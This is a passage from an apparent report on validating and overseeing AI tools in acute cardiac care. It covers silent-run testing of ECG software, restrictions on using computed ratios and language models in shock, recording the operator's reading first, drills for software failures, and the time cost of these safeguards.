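| Log the advice with the action taken | Errors that leave no trace | None if automatic; seconds for a reason | Gaps in incident reports show the need; the benefit is reasoning |

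### Testing the tool and limiting its use

In a silent run, the software analyses each case but the staff treating the patient cannot see its result. The hospital later compares the results with angiograms or pressure-wire readings. A test of an ECG tool should include everyone who arrives with chest pain. One such tool, Queen of Hearts, was far less sensitive in Swedish emergency departments than among US patients for whom the catheterisation laboratory had been activated. A test limited to activations could therefore badly mislead a hospital that plans to use the tool in its emergency department.

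The test takes longer than a salesperson might suggest. To estimate a sensitivity of about 92% to within five percentage points either way, a hospital needs this many patients with a blocked artery:

1.96² × 0.92 × 0.08 / 0.05² ≈ 113

A hospital that treats 150 such patients a year would need nine months to reach a sample of 113, and it would still learn almost nothing about rare groups. In Sharkey and colleagues' study, 35 of the 2,076 heart attacks with a culprit lesion were in patients with left bundle branch block, so the hospital's sample would include about two such patients. The silent run can show that a tool performs badly overall, but the hospital must rely on larger studies to assess the tool's known weak points.

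Those weak points belong on the list of decisions where staff may not use the tool, or may not use it alone. On present evidence, a sensible list would include these entries:

- A negative ECG result may not cancel an activation or rule out a blocked artery in a patient with left bundle branch block.
- A computed ratio may not be the reason to treat a second artery in a patient in shock.
- A computed ratio may not settle the treatment of a second artery during the first hours of a STEMI.
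- A language model may not advise on treatment while blood pressure is collapsing.

The CULPRIT-SHOCK trial gives the entry on shock the strongest support. The entry on language models is based on the reasoning that nobody could check a paragraph of advice in the seconds available.

Every entry on the list also rules out some good advice. Desroche and colleagues cite a randomised comparison in which general cardiologists managed complex diseases of the heart muscle with and without a language model. Specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Those doctors were not treating an emergency, but the result is a reason to review the list as evidence arrives and to avoid banning a tool everywhere because it is unsafe in some settings.

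### Checking advice at the table

An operator can state their own reading while a colleague is still running the software. Saying "I would leave this one" takes a few seconds, and if someone writes it down, the record can later show whether the software changed the decision. This would be harder in emergency departments, because an ECG machine may print its diagnosis beside the tracing. The hospital would have to hide that diagnosis until the doctor had entered a reading.

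Recording a reading first works against good advice as well as bad, as the earlier example of 100 cases showed. Doctors can already leave much good advice unused. In a trial described by Desroche and colleagues, physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those with ordinary resources scored 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than either group. The safeguard therefore makes most sense for experienced operators using a tool with doubtful local accuracy. It could do more harm than good for a junior doctor alone with a difficult ECG and a well-tested tool.

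When the software displays a number, the operator should also be able to see the artery outline and image frame used to calculate it. The operator can then confirm at a glance that the software chose the right artery, that contrast fills it, and that the outline follows its edges at the narrowest point. If the analysis appears only in the control room, a second screen at the table may be more useful than another software feature.

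Experiments on showing clinicians the basis of advice have had mixed results. Explanations did little to protect clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. In a randomised study by Desroche and colleagues, radiologists were 12.2 percentage points more accurate with a language model's step-by-step explanations than without the model, and 7.2 points more accurate than with the model's answer alone. However, an operator holding a wire cannot read several steps of explanation as a radiologist at a desk can.

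Desroche and colleagues recommend that users of language models frame the question carefully, supply the patient's details, and ask for sources and a counter-argument. In one study of 300 simulated patients with high blood pressure, accuracy ranged from 63% to 91% depending on the model and prompt, and some combinations made physicians perform worse than they did unaided. A hospital that wants to use a language model for urgent cases should write and test the prompt in advance, because staff won't have time to write a good one while treating a heart attack.

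### Settling disagreements in advance

A protocol for disagreement should take account of which error is worse. Among the 304 activations in Houston, automatically cancelling the team after a negative result from Queen of Hearts would have avoided 86 false activations but stood the team down for 20 patients with a blocked artery. A negative result could instead prompt a cardiologist to reread the tracing. In Sharkey and colleagues' study, a cardiologist found a pattern that warranted activation in 81 of 128 missed heart attacks. At that rate, rereading would have kept the team activated for about 13 of the 20 patients, though some false activations would also have gone ahead.

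The rule for a second artery can be simpler. If the operator and the software disagree about it and the patient is stable, the team finishes treating the culprit artery and decides about the other one later, or uses a pressure wire if there is a good reason to decide now. The COMPLETE trial supports the option of waiting.

An agreed rule also helps junior staff. A nurse who notices that the film is poor can ask for the protocol's next step, which is easier than telling a consultant that the number looks wrong.

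### Rehearsals and records

US experts recommend drills for rare emergencies in the laboratory. A hospital could add two for software failures. In one, the screen goes black and the team continues with a separate pressure display and its own measurements. In the other, the instructor shows a ratio of 0.77 based on an outline that follows the wrong edge, and watches whether anyone objects. A team that practises only for blank screens may learn to expect software failures to be obvious.

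Practice drills may be more useful than lectures. Desroche and colleagues cite a trial in which confidently worded but wrong advice misled physicians who had training in AI, and they suggest that overruling a model's confident advice may be the hardest skill to learn. For now, the case for teaching that skill through drills in a catheterisation laboratory rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

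After the procedure, the hospital needs a record of the software version, the films and outline, the software's result and advice, the operator's own reading, the action taken and any later wire reading. A brief reason is useful whether the operator followed the advice or overrode it. If the hospital asks for a reason only after an override, a tired operator has a small incentive to agree with the software.

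A hospital will find few errors in its own log unless somebody also checks the advice that looked right. If it analyses 300 narrowings a year with FFRangio and 8% of the results are wrong, as in FAST-FFR, there will be 24 errors a year. If the team passes a pressure wire in every tenth case, whatever the FFRangio result, it will find two or three of them. Hospitals would therefore have to pool their logs to learn in which patients or arteries the software is often wrong.

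### The objection that checks delay treatment

Delay harms STEMI patients, so a cardiologist might object to adding safeguards before treatment. Each safeguard may take little time, but a form, a second reading and a telephone call could together take longer than the software saves. In ARISE, the software saved between 6 and 14 minutes.

However, the hospital can finish the silent run, the list, the protocol and the drills before any patient arrives, and can complete the log afterwards. Only the operator's own reading and a look at the outline remain during the procedure, and at the upper estimates these take 35 seconds. By the earlier estimate of the harm from delay, 35 seconds would cause about one additional death in 7,000 patients whose risk was 10%. Checks on a second artery do not cause this delay, because the culprit artery is already open.

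When a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, staff have only seconds to act and cannot check the tool's advice, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whether they may use the tool at all in that situation. Simple alarms may be acceptable because they prompt the team to look at the patient rather than to start a treatment.

Preparation also takes staff time, which is scarcest in small hospitals. A remote emergency department with no cardiologist may benefit most from an ECG tool but have the fewest patients to test it on. If 20 patients a year arrive with a blocked artery, the silent run described above would take almost six years. The department would do better to share a test with similar hospitals and, until that is finished, send unclear ECGs to a cardiologist elsewhere.
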